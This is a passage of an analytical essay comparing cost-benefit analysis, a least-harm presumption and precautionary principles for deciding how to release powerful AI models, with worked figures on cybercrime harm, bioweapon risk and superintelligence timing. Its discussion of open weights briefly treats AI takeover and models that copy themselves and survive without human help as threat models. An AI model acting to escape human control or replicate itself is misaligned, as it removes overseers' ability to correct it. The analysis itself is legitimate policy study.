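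A developer cannot use these numbers to decide what risk to accept. Jones calls his yearly extinction risks "completely made up", and raising the risk from 1% to 2% reverses the decision. The expected cost is then 12% of consumption against a gain of 10%, so the planner never starts, whatever the curvature. The model also leaves out spending on safety. In the model, the certain death of a tenth of the population is exactly as bad as a one in ten chance that everyone dies, although many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

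In the model, cost-benefit analysis can be cautious without a presumption. A margin of 2 would stop the planner from starting even at a yearly risk of 1%, because the gain would have to exceed 12% and is only 10%. A cost-benefit analyst could object that the high value of life and the curvature of utility already make the planner careful, so the margin counts the same caution twice. Defenders of the margin can answer that curvature describes the gambles people would take with their own lives, while the margin is meant to reflect that a developer is gambling with other people's lives.

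### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's working paper takes the medical gains much further. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and it counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

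(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal.

The 97% figure comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Most of the paper is about the more realistic choice of how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. During a year's wait, the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Suppose the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and research cuts this risk by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by two percentage points. But people also lose about 2.5% of their 80% chance of living to see a successful launch, which is another two points. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, and the best delay Bostrom finds is only 8.1 months. If the risk starts at 50%, people gain five points in the first year and lose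 little more than one, and the best delay is 9.4 years.

Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system and can test it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that stage quickly and pause for a few months or years before the launch. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work to less careful countries or becoming a permanent ban.

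The most doubtful input is the 1,400 years of life. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to 33%. Discounting the future also lowers it. At the 3% yearly rate that Bostrom uses in several of his models, the highest acceptable risk for launching now instead of never is about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years. He also accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait if they arrived without superintelligence, because people would be less likely to die during the delay.

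Critics have mostly attacked what the paper leaves out. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that it ignores future generations and assumes that living people care only about their own well-being and that of other living people, when many also want humanity to continue. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Bostrom also writes that his analysis supports no particular policy on its own.

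Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong raised similar concerns. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out the implications of a view with a long history in philosophy, even if the view is incomplete. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. His reply is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it gives less support to relying on the result when deciding whether to launch a system that could end humanity.

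The model also handles the distribution of benefits and harms poorly. Bostrom notes that one could read the risk as the expected share of people who die. The formula would then justify a launch that was certain to kill 96 people in every 100 and gave the other four 1,400 years of life each, because the average would rise from 40 years to 56. The compensation test is hard to apply here because the survivors could not compensate the dead.

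With different inputs, the same kind of analysis can favour going slower. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between customers, research on more capable AI and safety research. At full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of control over AI is 75%, a figure that Gan takes from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the company does safety research first, the chance falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. Gan does not weigh the lower risk against the lost value, but it is hard to think of a weighting that would favour full speed. The weakest part of the analysis is its assumption about how much safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. If the research is much less productive than Gan assumes, the company cannot keep the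 risk low without a longer delay.

### Two arguments about open weights

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimates that publishing the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed behind good safeguards. He still thinks the benefits are probably larger. Open weights help researchers outside the big companies study AI safety, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Greenblatt expects both to reduce the risk that AI systems take control from people.

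Greenblatt's stated inputs do not produce 100,000 deaths. He puts the death toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million, and thinks open weights would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. Multiplying 30 million by 0.1% gives 30,000 expected deaths a year. To get 100,000, the added chance would have to be about 0.33%, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people. He says the worst pandemics account for much of the expected harm, which may explain the difference, but he gives no figures for them.

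A reader roughly checked the estimate against history. Epidemics and pandemics between 1900 and 2023 killed people at a rate equivalent to 2.36 million deaths a year in today's population, so an extra 100,000 would add about 4%. The estimate looks modest by that comparison, but the historical record cannot show how many people would use a model to start a pandemic, and Greenblatt says his estimate depends heavily on this.

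Greenblatt values a life at $1 million to $10 million, so 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. The smaller figure of 30,000 deaths would change this part of his argument, because the benefits would then need to be worth only $30 billion to $300 billion a year to outweigh the deaths.

The benefit to safety is even more uncertain than the number of deaths. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or around 1.6 billion people. Open weights would make up for 100,000 deaths if they cut that total by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction, because open weights also help outsiders build more capable AI. A margin of 3 would raise the required cut to about one part in 5,500, which is also too small to detect.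 The decision therefore depends much more on who bears the burden of proof than on the margin.

Greenblatt does not campaign for these releases, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company that published such weights would be acting aggressively unless an impartial, legitimate outside body had made the decision. He also expects open weights to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He says the benefits of open weights would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. A cost-benefit analysis should include that alternative, which might beat both open weights and ordinary closed access without any presumption in its favour.

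Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, defends open weights without estimating deaths or benefits. He argues that if developers publish only models weaker than their best closed ones, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a few large firms. They will be unable to inspect it properly, adapt it freely or keep their data from those firms. To show how much people already do with open models, he counts over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

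Those counts show that people want open models, but not how much they would lose if open models were a year behind closed ones. On the risks, Brooks wrote that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That claim became harder to defend a year later, when Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

Brooks wants regulators to permit powerful open models by default. They could restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less costly measure could reduce, and only on evidence that met a minimum level of confidence. A cost-benefit analyst would still count a risk when the evidence for it is weak. If half of experts think a model adds no risk of a disaster and half think it adds a risk of 2 in 1,000, the analyst uses the average, 1 in 1,000. Under Brooks's rule, regulators might have to ignore that risk. He does not require the same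 level of evidence for the risk that a few firms will come to control the technology. His rule is also a presumption, but it favours openness and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict a model.

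## The case for precaution

Brooks would have regulators leave a powerful model alone until the evidence against it reached a minimum level. Supporters of precaution think waiting for evidence has often gone badly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded dangers such as asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and such proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

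The philosopher Daniel Steel argues from such cases that if regulators keep making the same kind of serious mistake, they should look for a way to correct it. He also examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution, and found that governments had often not regulated at all. Where they had, the measures were mostly mild and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. Steel thinks regulators tend to delay when the profits from going ahead come soon and go to influential people, while the harms are uncertain or far off. Many decisions to launch an AI model fit this description. But withholding a useful model could cause much larger losses than requiring a warning label, so Steel's cases don't show that precaution in AI would do little harm.

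Supporters also doubt that cost-benefit analysis can handle the distant future. Stephen Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, objects to the way economists discount future losses by a few percent a year. In an example he cites, flooding 500 years from now destroys all the real estate in Denmark, worth about $238 billion. At a discount rate of 5%, that loss is worth $6 today. Gardiner also reports John Broome's view that society will change too much over such long periods for anyone to do a detailed cost-benefit analysis. Analysts of AI have a similar problem. Jones, for example, had to make up the extinction risks in his model.

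### Five versions of the principle

Two well-known versions of the precautionary principle came out of conferences. One is in the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development. The other is the Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote at a meeting six years after Rio. Gardiner, Steel and Sunstein have each proposed a version too.

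| Version | Trigger | Standard of evidence | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 (1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Less than full scientific certainty | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | Take precautions, examine all alternatives and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity |
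| Gardiner's restricted maximin (2006) | An unacceptable outcome | The outcome is realistic, but nobody has reliable probabilities | Choose the option with the best worst case |
| Steel's proportionality version (2014) | A threat to a chosen safety target | The lowest standard at which the rule does not forbid its own remedy | Take the least costly precaution that the rule can consistently recommend |
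| Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle (2005) | A potential catastrophe | Nobody can assign it a probability | Keep a large margin of safety, at the least cost |

The Rio version is weak because it rules out only one excuse for delay. A government that accepts the danger may still do nothing if every remedy costs too much. The Wingspread statement requires action and puts the burden of proof on a developer that wants to release a model. Defenders usually take this to mean evidence of safety up to some threshold, not absolute proof, but the statement does not set one.

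Gardiner's version starts from a rule called maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose one option could yield 7 or 6 units of well-being, and another could yield 15 or 5. Under maximin, the first is better because its worst outcome is 1 unit higher, even though its best outcome is 8 units lower. Few people would choose this way in general, so Gardiner limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from the American philosopher John Rawls.

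Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that Sunstein does not ask regulators to do a cost-benefit analysis of the catastrophes his version of the precautionary principle covers, only to achieve their aim as cheaply as they can.

Most versions of precaution apply to fewer decisions than the least-harm presumption does. A developer whose model might slightly increase spam would have to apply the presumption, because spam is a harm, but spam is neither serious nor irreversible enough to trigger the Rio version. But once a threat is serious enough, precaution can be much stricter. A large enough benefit always overrides the presumption, whatever the margin k, whereas under maximin no benefit can justify the more harmful option if its worst case is worse than the alternative's. If publishing a model's weights could lead to a million deaths and withholding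 them could not lead to anything as bad, maximin forbids publication even if the model might otherwise save a hundred million lives. Another strict version, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, rules out any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed level.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for paying special attention to the worst case. Ambiguity aversion means acting as if the probabilities are unfavourable when nobody knows them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. If ambiguity aversion is a developer's only reason for precaution, more testing removes that reason if it provides good evidence about the probabilities. A risk-avoidant developer may still hold back after seeing the same evidence.

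In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak develops risk avoidance into an alternative to strong precaution. She objects that strong precaution makes people care only about the worst case and ignore the risks of the precautions themselves. Under her rule, a decision-maker starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each further possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. In an expected-value calculation, that weight is the probability of getting at least that improvement, but a risk-avoidant person uses a smaller number, such as the square of the probability.

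Suppose publishing a model's weights has a 99% chance of bringing a benefit of 1 unit and a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 50. Withholding them brings 0. The expected value of publishing is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so a cost-benefit analyst publishes. With squared probabilities, the value of publishing is

−50 + 0.99² × 51 ≈ −0.01

and the developer withholds the weights. If the benefit were 2 units, the same calculation would give about 0.97 and the developer would publish. Maximin would forbid publication in both cases.

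The least-harm presumption with a margin of 2 gives the same answers as Buchak's rule here. The expected harm is 0.5, so the expected benefit must exceed 1, and it is 0.99 in the first case and 1.98 in the second. The match is close because squaring the probabilities nearly doubles the weight of a 1% disaster. Someone who rejects the moral distinction between harming and helping could therefore still accept something like a margin for rare disasters. But risk avoidance gives no reason for a margin when the harm is certain.

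Buchak also argues that when you choose for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know, you should presume that they would take a risk only if every reasonable person would. She applies this to future generations affected by climate policy. It seems to apply to AI too, since a developer that publishes a dangerous model takes a risk on behalf of people it has never consulted.

### Gardiner's conditions and a dangerous model

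A developer whose model might help amateurs make a weapon that kills many thousands of people would want to know whether Gardiner's rule forbids publishing the weights.

Gardiner's rule applies only if knowledge of the probabilities is impossible or extremely insecure. This condition seems to be met for biological weapons, since Anterola and colleagues and Greenblatt had so little evidence. It is more doubtful for cyberattacks, where Anterola and colleagues had more evidence.

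The philosopher Greg Bognar thinks decision-makers don't need a special rule when probabilities are unknown. He would treat the possible outcomes as equally likely and maximise expected value, which he says leads to the same choices as Gardiner's rule in the cases that rule covers. But the result can depend on how someone lists the outcomes. If the list is "attack" and "no attack", each gets a probability of one half. Listing biological and chemical attacks separately raises the total chance of an attack to two thirds. Bognar's critics also object that made-up probabilities give decision-makers an illusion of control.

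Gardiner also requires that the decision-maker care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. This condition is hard to meet if the cautious option is to keep the model internal, because a wider release might help to cure diseases. It is easier to meet if the cautious option still gives vetted researchers access, because open weights would then add less. Jones's model offers some support when extra wealth quickly loses its value, but longer lives don't lose value in the same way. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. People who would accept a small risk of disaster for a large enough gain will reject this interpretation.

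The options that maximin rules out must have unacceptable outcomes, and the worst outcome of the cautious option must be acceptable. Hardly anyone would dispute that thousands of deaths are unacceptable, but people disagree about what could happen if the developer withholds the weights. A rival might publish a similar model anyway, or a natural pandemic might kill people whom wider access would have helped to save. If those outcomes are as bad as the attack, withholding the weights does not guarantee an acceptable outcome.

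Finally, the outcomes must be realistic. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Mass-casualty weapons easily meet this requirement, since the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. It is less clear that a particular model would enable an attack that would otherwise fail, because an amateur who gets correct answers about viruses may still fail in the laboratory. Tests of practical work would help settle this better than written questions.

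Gardiner's conditions therefore give more support to choosing trusted access over open weights than to keeping a useful model from everyone. He presents his version as a core principle that fits clear cases of precaution, such as buying insurance. *There is no core to precaution (2009)* disputes this, arguing that a variety of precautionary practices used in navigation fit people's intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. If so, a developer whose case fails Gardiner's conditions may still have good reasons to take other precautions.

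### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

AI developers already use a mild form of precaution when they classify their models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

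Similarly, when toxicologists set safe doses for people, they often divide a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100 because they don't know how much more sensitive people might be. They don't necessarily believe that people are 100 times as sensitive. In the same way, a precautionary classification determines how a developer treats a model until better evidence is available. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

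The case for treating models as dangerous until shown otherwise depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a developer wrongly treats a harmless model as dangerous, it pays for unnecessary security and some users have legitimate requests refused. If it wrongly treats a dangerous model as harmless, people may die. This default also gives the developer a reason to test its models well, since it can avoid the safeguards only by ruling the danger out. If models were presumed safe until proven dangerous, a developer could avoid the safeguards by not testing.

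Both companies still released their systems to the public. Their classifications led to stronger safeguards but, like capability thresholds in general, did not require the companies to compare release options. In this respect, precautionary classification is closer to the Rio version than to maximin or the least-harm presumption.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein's best-known objection is to strong precaution, which he takes to require regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Regulation creates such risks too, so the rule forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, criminals might use a published model to attack a hospital, but if the model is withheld, an attack might succeed because the hospital's defenders couldn't use it. Strong precaution therefore forbids both publishing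 the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks weaker versions avoid this problem only by being trivial, because everyone already agrees that regulators needn't wait for absolute proof.

One reply is that Gardiner's conditions exclude small and far-fetched risks, so his rule does not forbid an option merely because something might go wrong. If both options could realistically lead to a catastrophe, the rule may not apply, and the developer has to decide some other way.

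Steel replies that a usable precautionary rule must be consistent, meaning it must not forbid the precaution it recommends. Suppose a developer's safety target is that none of its decisions should raise the chance of an attack that kills thousands. If any conceivable threat counts, the rule forbids withholding the model as well as publishing it. The developer then raises the standard of evidence until the rule no longer forbids its own remedy, perhaps by counting only threats that expert testers have partly reproduced. If publishing the weights poses such a threat and filtered public access does not, the developer can choose filtered access, provided no less burdensome option would meet the target.

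Steel also denies that weak precaution is trivial. He thinks that if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, regulators cannot rely on cost-benefit analysis, because it delays decisions when probabilities are missing. Regulators have also often treated a lack of proof as a reason to wait, whatever they say they believe. Steel's reply to the charge of paralysis is less complete, because much depends on the choice of safety target. A developer whose target was to protect hospitals from attack might conclude that withholding the model was the threat to guard against.

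Even supporters of precaution can disagree about which option is cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that iron acetate might save, though the treatment would harm animals that drink from it. He values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Some experts think the treatment will save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and some think it will die either way. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, favours leaving the lake alone. Another rule, minimax regret, minimises how much worse a choice could turn out than the best alternative. It favours treatment, which could turn out 5 units worse, over doing nothing, which could turn out 7 units worse. Hansson thinks maximin better captures precaution, but economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry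 Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. A developer deciding whether to give defenders a powerful hacking tool could face the same disagreement.

Another objection is mathematical. Peterson, who formulated a strict version of the principle himself, argues that precise versions conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice. The economist Alan Randall replies that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least some knowledge of their relative likelihoods, which people often lack when they need precaution. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are unclear and values are hard to compare, so Randall's reply may not be enough.

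### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle combined with the right to life. Precaution began in environmental law, but treaties and courts have since applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and public health. They consider it a general principle of international law that also covers dangerous technologies. Under the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those that never cause a death. In a case against Australia, it considered dangers that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but states must regulate companies whose activities threaten life.

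Several authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite are less favourable to their argument. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. In a 2010 dispute over pulp mills, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. The European Court of Human Rights has sometimes required a "real and immediate risk" to life before a state must act. Druzin and colleagues want AI developers to bear the burden of proof because developers know most about their products, but they admit that this reading lacks enough international support. Their argument is a reasonable proposal for extending the law, but it does not show that the law already extends that far.

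Some critics of precaution think AI's benefits should settle the question. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that these benefits are certain while experts disagree about whether AI threatens humanity's existence, so regulators should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argue that exaggerated fears of AI lead to unnecessary barriers and slower economic growth. Druzin and colleagues reply that international law calls for cost-effective precautions, which is different from requiring a precaution's benefits to exceed its costs. They add that critics such as McGinnis draw on Sunstein, who accepts precaution against catastrophes of unknown probability.

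The appeal to Sunstein is a good answer to McGinnis. But cost-effectiveness is only a guide to reaching a given level of safety cheaply, so it leaves open how much safety is worth paying for, which is a large part of Castro and McLaughlin's complaint. Waiting for more knowledge, as McGinnis advises, works only if the knowledge arrives in time to act on it. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," an ambassador said on behalf of small island states during climate negotiations in 1991.

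The obligation Druzin and colleagues argue for falls on states and concerns human extinction. Even if they are right, a developer could not use their argument to choose between trusted access and open weights, because they leave open what form regulation should take.

### The opposite default

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. He starts from people's freedom to develop new technology and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. He also wants decision-makers to count the benefits lost through a restriction as fully as the harms it prevents, and to prioritise known threats over hypothetical ones. Brooks's rule for open weights is similar. When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, More's principle favours release, whereas the Wingspread statement favours restriction.

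More is right that lost benefits should count, but this does not require a default in favour of release. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth giving up some immediate benefit to keep a reversible option open when people expect to learn more later. A developer that withholds weights this year can publish them next year if they prove safe, but it cannot withdraw weights it has already published. The deaths of patients while it waits are also irreversible, so the value of keeping options open is not always a reason to delay.

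## How the three rules choose among five ways to release one model

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues estimate how much cybercrime each of the five release options would add in a year if the model were as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026. They give no matching figures for benefits, so the benefits below are invented. The comparison illustrates how the three rules work and is not a sound basis for deciding how to release a real model.

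### From attacks to dollars

The estimate starts with the harm that cybercrime does without the new model, about $500 billion a year. That total comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a technical report that has not had formal peer review. Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of crime and apply their formula for expected harm to each. For phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up their passwords, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 10% and a loss of $10,000 per successful attempt, which comes to $80 billion a year.

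They then calculate the harm that AI would add to each kind of crime:

added harm = q × N₀ × P × h × s

Here N₀ is the number of attempts without the model, and q is the number of extra attempts as a share of N₀. P is the chance that an extra attempt succeeds, h is the loss from each success, and s is the exposure under a release option compared with ordinary public access. For phishing, q is 0.2 and P is 0.12, so public access would lead to 16 million extra attempts and 1.92 million extra victims, who would lose $19.2 billion. The formula leaves out the harm that criminals would do without the model.

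For ransomware attacks on large companies, where criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, P is 0.6. Anterola and colleagues take this figure from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated network takeover in six of ten attempts. The total for all ten kinds of crime is $67.9 billion a year under public access.

The exposure factor s is 1 for public access by definition, and Anterola and colleagues set it at 2 for open weights. Under filtered access it ranges from 0.45 to 0.6. Under trusted access it is 0.001 for the least skilled criminals but 0.09 for states, which are much harder to keep out. Anterola and colleagues call these factors "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and warn against using them in release decisions until someone has checked them independently.

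| Release option | Added cyber harm, $bn a year | Benefit, $bn a year (invented) | Benefit minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Under 0.01 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Trusted access | 0.32 | 25 | 24.7 |
| Filtered public access | 39.3 | 90 | 50.7 |
| Ordinary public access | 67.9 | 110 | 42.1 |
| Open weights | 135.8 | 150 | 14.2 |

The invented benefit figures rise with each step because more people can use the model in more ways. Open weights get the largest figure because of the advantages that Toh and Jain list, most of which *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also recognises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous, which would be hard to say of Mythos Preview.

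### The three choices

Cost-benefit analysis picks filtered access, which has the largest net benefit at $50.7 billion.

A developer that follows the least-harm presumption with a margin of 2 starts from internal use. Trusted access adds $20 billion of benefit for about $0.3 billion of harm, so it replaces internal use as the provisional choice. Filtered access would then add $65 billion of benefit for $39 billion of harm, but it fails because the margin requires more than $78 billion of benefit. Compared with trusted access, public access adds $85 billion of benefit but needs $135 billion, and open weights add $125 billion but need $271 billion, so the developer stays with trusted access.

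If the developer compared filtered access directly with internal use, filtered access would instead pass, because it would add $85 billion of benefit for $39.3 billion of harm. But that comparison credits filtered access with $20 billion of benefit that trusted access would have provided with almost no harm. Drug D passed in the same way when the doctor compared it only with drug A.

A simple version of precaution, similar to Steel's safety target, caps added harm at $1 billion a year and selects the most beneficial option below that ceiling, which here is trusted access. Filtered access is far above the ceiling, because it removes only about 42% of the harm that public access would cause and would have to remove about 98.5% to meet it. California's SB 53 also uses a $1 billion figure, but for damage from a single incident. The totals here come mostly from large numbers of small crimes, so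 a model could exceed this ceiling without ever causing a catastrophe as the law defines it.

The presumption and precaution agree in this case, but they respond differently to a change in benefits. Suppose filtered access is worth $110 billion and public access $115 billion, and nothing else changes. Filtered access now adds $85 billion of benefit over trusted access, which is more than the $78 billion the presumption requires. Public access adds only another $5 billion of benefit for nearly $29 billion of harm, so it fails. The presumption therefore picks filtered access, as cost-benefit analysis does. Precaution still picks trusted access, and would do so even if filtered access were worth $1 trillion.

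The result depends heavily on where the ceiling is. GovAI, the research organisation that published the $500 billion estimate, notes in its summary *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cross commonly cited damage thresholds. A 20% rise is $100 billion, and a ceiling at that level would allow ordinary public access.

### What a fixed margin amounts to

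The presumption's test for replacing option x with option y can be rearranged as

B(y) − k × H(y) > B(x) − k × H(x)

Each option therefore has a score, its benefit minus k times its harm, and the developer switches only to an option with a higher score. By the end of the list, the developer has the option with the highest score. If two options tie, it keeps the less harmful one.

With a margin of 2 and the original benefits, trusted access scores 24.4, filtered access 11.4 and internal use about 5. Public access and open weights have negative scores. With the higher benefits, filtered access scores 31.4 and overtakes trusted access. A cost-benefit analyst who counted every dollar of harm twice would make the same choices. So if the margin is fixed and everyone agrees on the options and the numbers, the presumption is just cost-benefit analysis with extra weight on harm.

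How much the exact margin matters depends on the benefits. With the original benefits, the developer picks trusted access at any margin k from about 1.7 to 60, so people who disagree about whether k should be 2 or 10 can still agree on the release. With the higher benefits, the developer picks filtered access only if k is below about 2.2.

People rarely agree on the numbers, and when they don't, the burden of proof can affect which option is chosen. Suppose the evidence shows only that filtered access is worth between $90 billion and $130 billion, with every value in that range equally likely. The weighted analyst uses the average, $110 billion, and picks filtered access. Under the presumption, whoever wants filtered access has to show that it is worth more than about $103 billion. The chance that it is worth that much is roughly two in three, so if the developer requires 90% confidence,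 it stays with trusted access until better evidence arrives.

The duty to look for alternatives matters too. If nobody had thought of trusted access, a margin of 2 would have led the developer from internal use to filtered access, with about $39 billion more harm a year. A company that wants a wide release has an incentive to leave out the option that would rule it out. Leaving out an option would also distort a weighted cost-benefit analysis, but the presumption at least requires the developer to search for less harmful options before it calculates.

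The match with weighted cost-benefit analysis also depends on using the same margin for every comparison. A company might require a margin of 2 for large increases in harm but only 1 for increases below $20 billion. It could not go straight from trusted to filtered access, but it could get there in two equal steps through a halfway option, with each step adding $32.5 billion of benefit for $19.5 billion of harm. A fixed margin prevents this because each small step fails for the same reason as the large one.

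### How the choices change with the estimates

The starting figure of $500 billion is very uncertain, with a GovAI 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every estimate of added harm scales in proportion to it. Anterola and colleagues also test what happens if defenders use AI to prevent some of the crime by less skilled attackers. The table keeps the original invented benefits and cuts that crime by the same percentage under every release option.

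| Assumption | Cost-benefit analysis | Presumption, k = 2 | Precaution, $1bn ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | Filtered access | Trusted access | Trusted access |
| Cybercrime costs $100bn | Open weights | Open weights | Trusted access |
| Cybercrime costs $1tn | Trusted access | Trusted access | Trusted access |
| Defence prevents 25% of low-skill harm | Filtered access | Filtered access | Trusted access |
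| Defence prevents 50% | Public access | Filtered access | Trusted access |
| Defence prevents 75% | Open weights | Filtered access | Trusted access |
| Defence prevents all of it | Open weights | Open weights | Trusted access |

Doubling the starting figure affects the choice exactly as doubling the margin does, since both double the weight of harm against benefit. A tenfold uncertainty about cybercrime can therefore matter far more than whether k is set to 1 or 2.

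The presumption's choice of trusted access is especially fragile, because it changes to filtered access if the starting figure falls below about $417 billion. The starting figure is GovAI's $500 billion, which consists of roughly $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in costs to businesses and $100 billion in extra spending on defence. Anterola and colleagues spread the whole amount across successful attacks, treating the defence spending as a loss from those attacks. Leaving it out would reduce the starting figure to $400 billion and change the presumption's choice. There is a case for keeping some of it, because more attacks would probably lead to more defence spending, but spending need not grow at the same rate as attacks.

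Anterola and colleagues also estimate the success rate of a network attack by multiplying the chances of completing each stage. This gives 0.084 instead of 0.6, a sevenfold difference they do not explain. With the lower rate, the harm from public access falls to about $52 billion, and the presumption again moves to filtered access.

Precaution depends heavily on the exposure factor for trusted access, though it looks steady in the table. If criminals got through the identity checks a little more than three times as often as Anterola and colleagues assume, trusted access would exceed the ceiling and the developer would have to keep the model internal, giving up $20 billion of benefit to avoid little more than $1 billion of harm. Under the presumption, the developer would still choose trusted access until the checks were about 20 times worse than assumed. Nobody has measured how well the checks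 work, so this sensitivity is a serious weakness of a low ceiling.

The results for defensive use also need care. If the benefit figures already include better protection against crime, lowering the harm estimate for the same protection counts it twice. The reduction should differ between release options, because defenders need access to the model to use it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how restricting a model can give skilled attackers a head start. They may steal it or find a substitute before ordinary defenders get comparable access. That doesn't settle whether to release the model, because wider access also helps less skilled criminals, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released.

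On Commey's illustrative figures, moving from controlled access to open weights with default safeguards adds 0.74 units of benefit and 0.40 units of harm. The move passes a cost-benefit test but fails if the test requires a margin of 2. Commey's first choice is not one of the five options: it is to give selected defenders the model for a while before publishing the weights. The ranking is sensitive to the inputs. Across three sets of 2,048 input combinations, controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of cases when the inputs varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide.

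The last row of the table shows how much the choice of release depends on ordinary crime. The least skilled attackers account for $49.65 billion of the harm under public access, or 73%, mostly through phishing, fraud and simple malicious software. Without that harm, both cost-benefit analysis and the presumption would choose open weights. But Anterola and colleagues describe this share as a modelling choice, because they picked the figures for the ten kinds of crime to add up to $500 billion.

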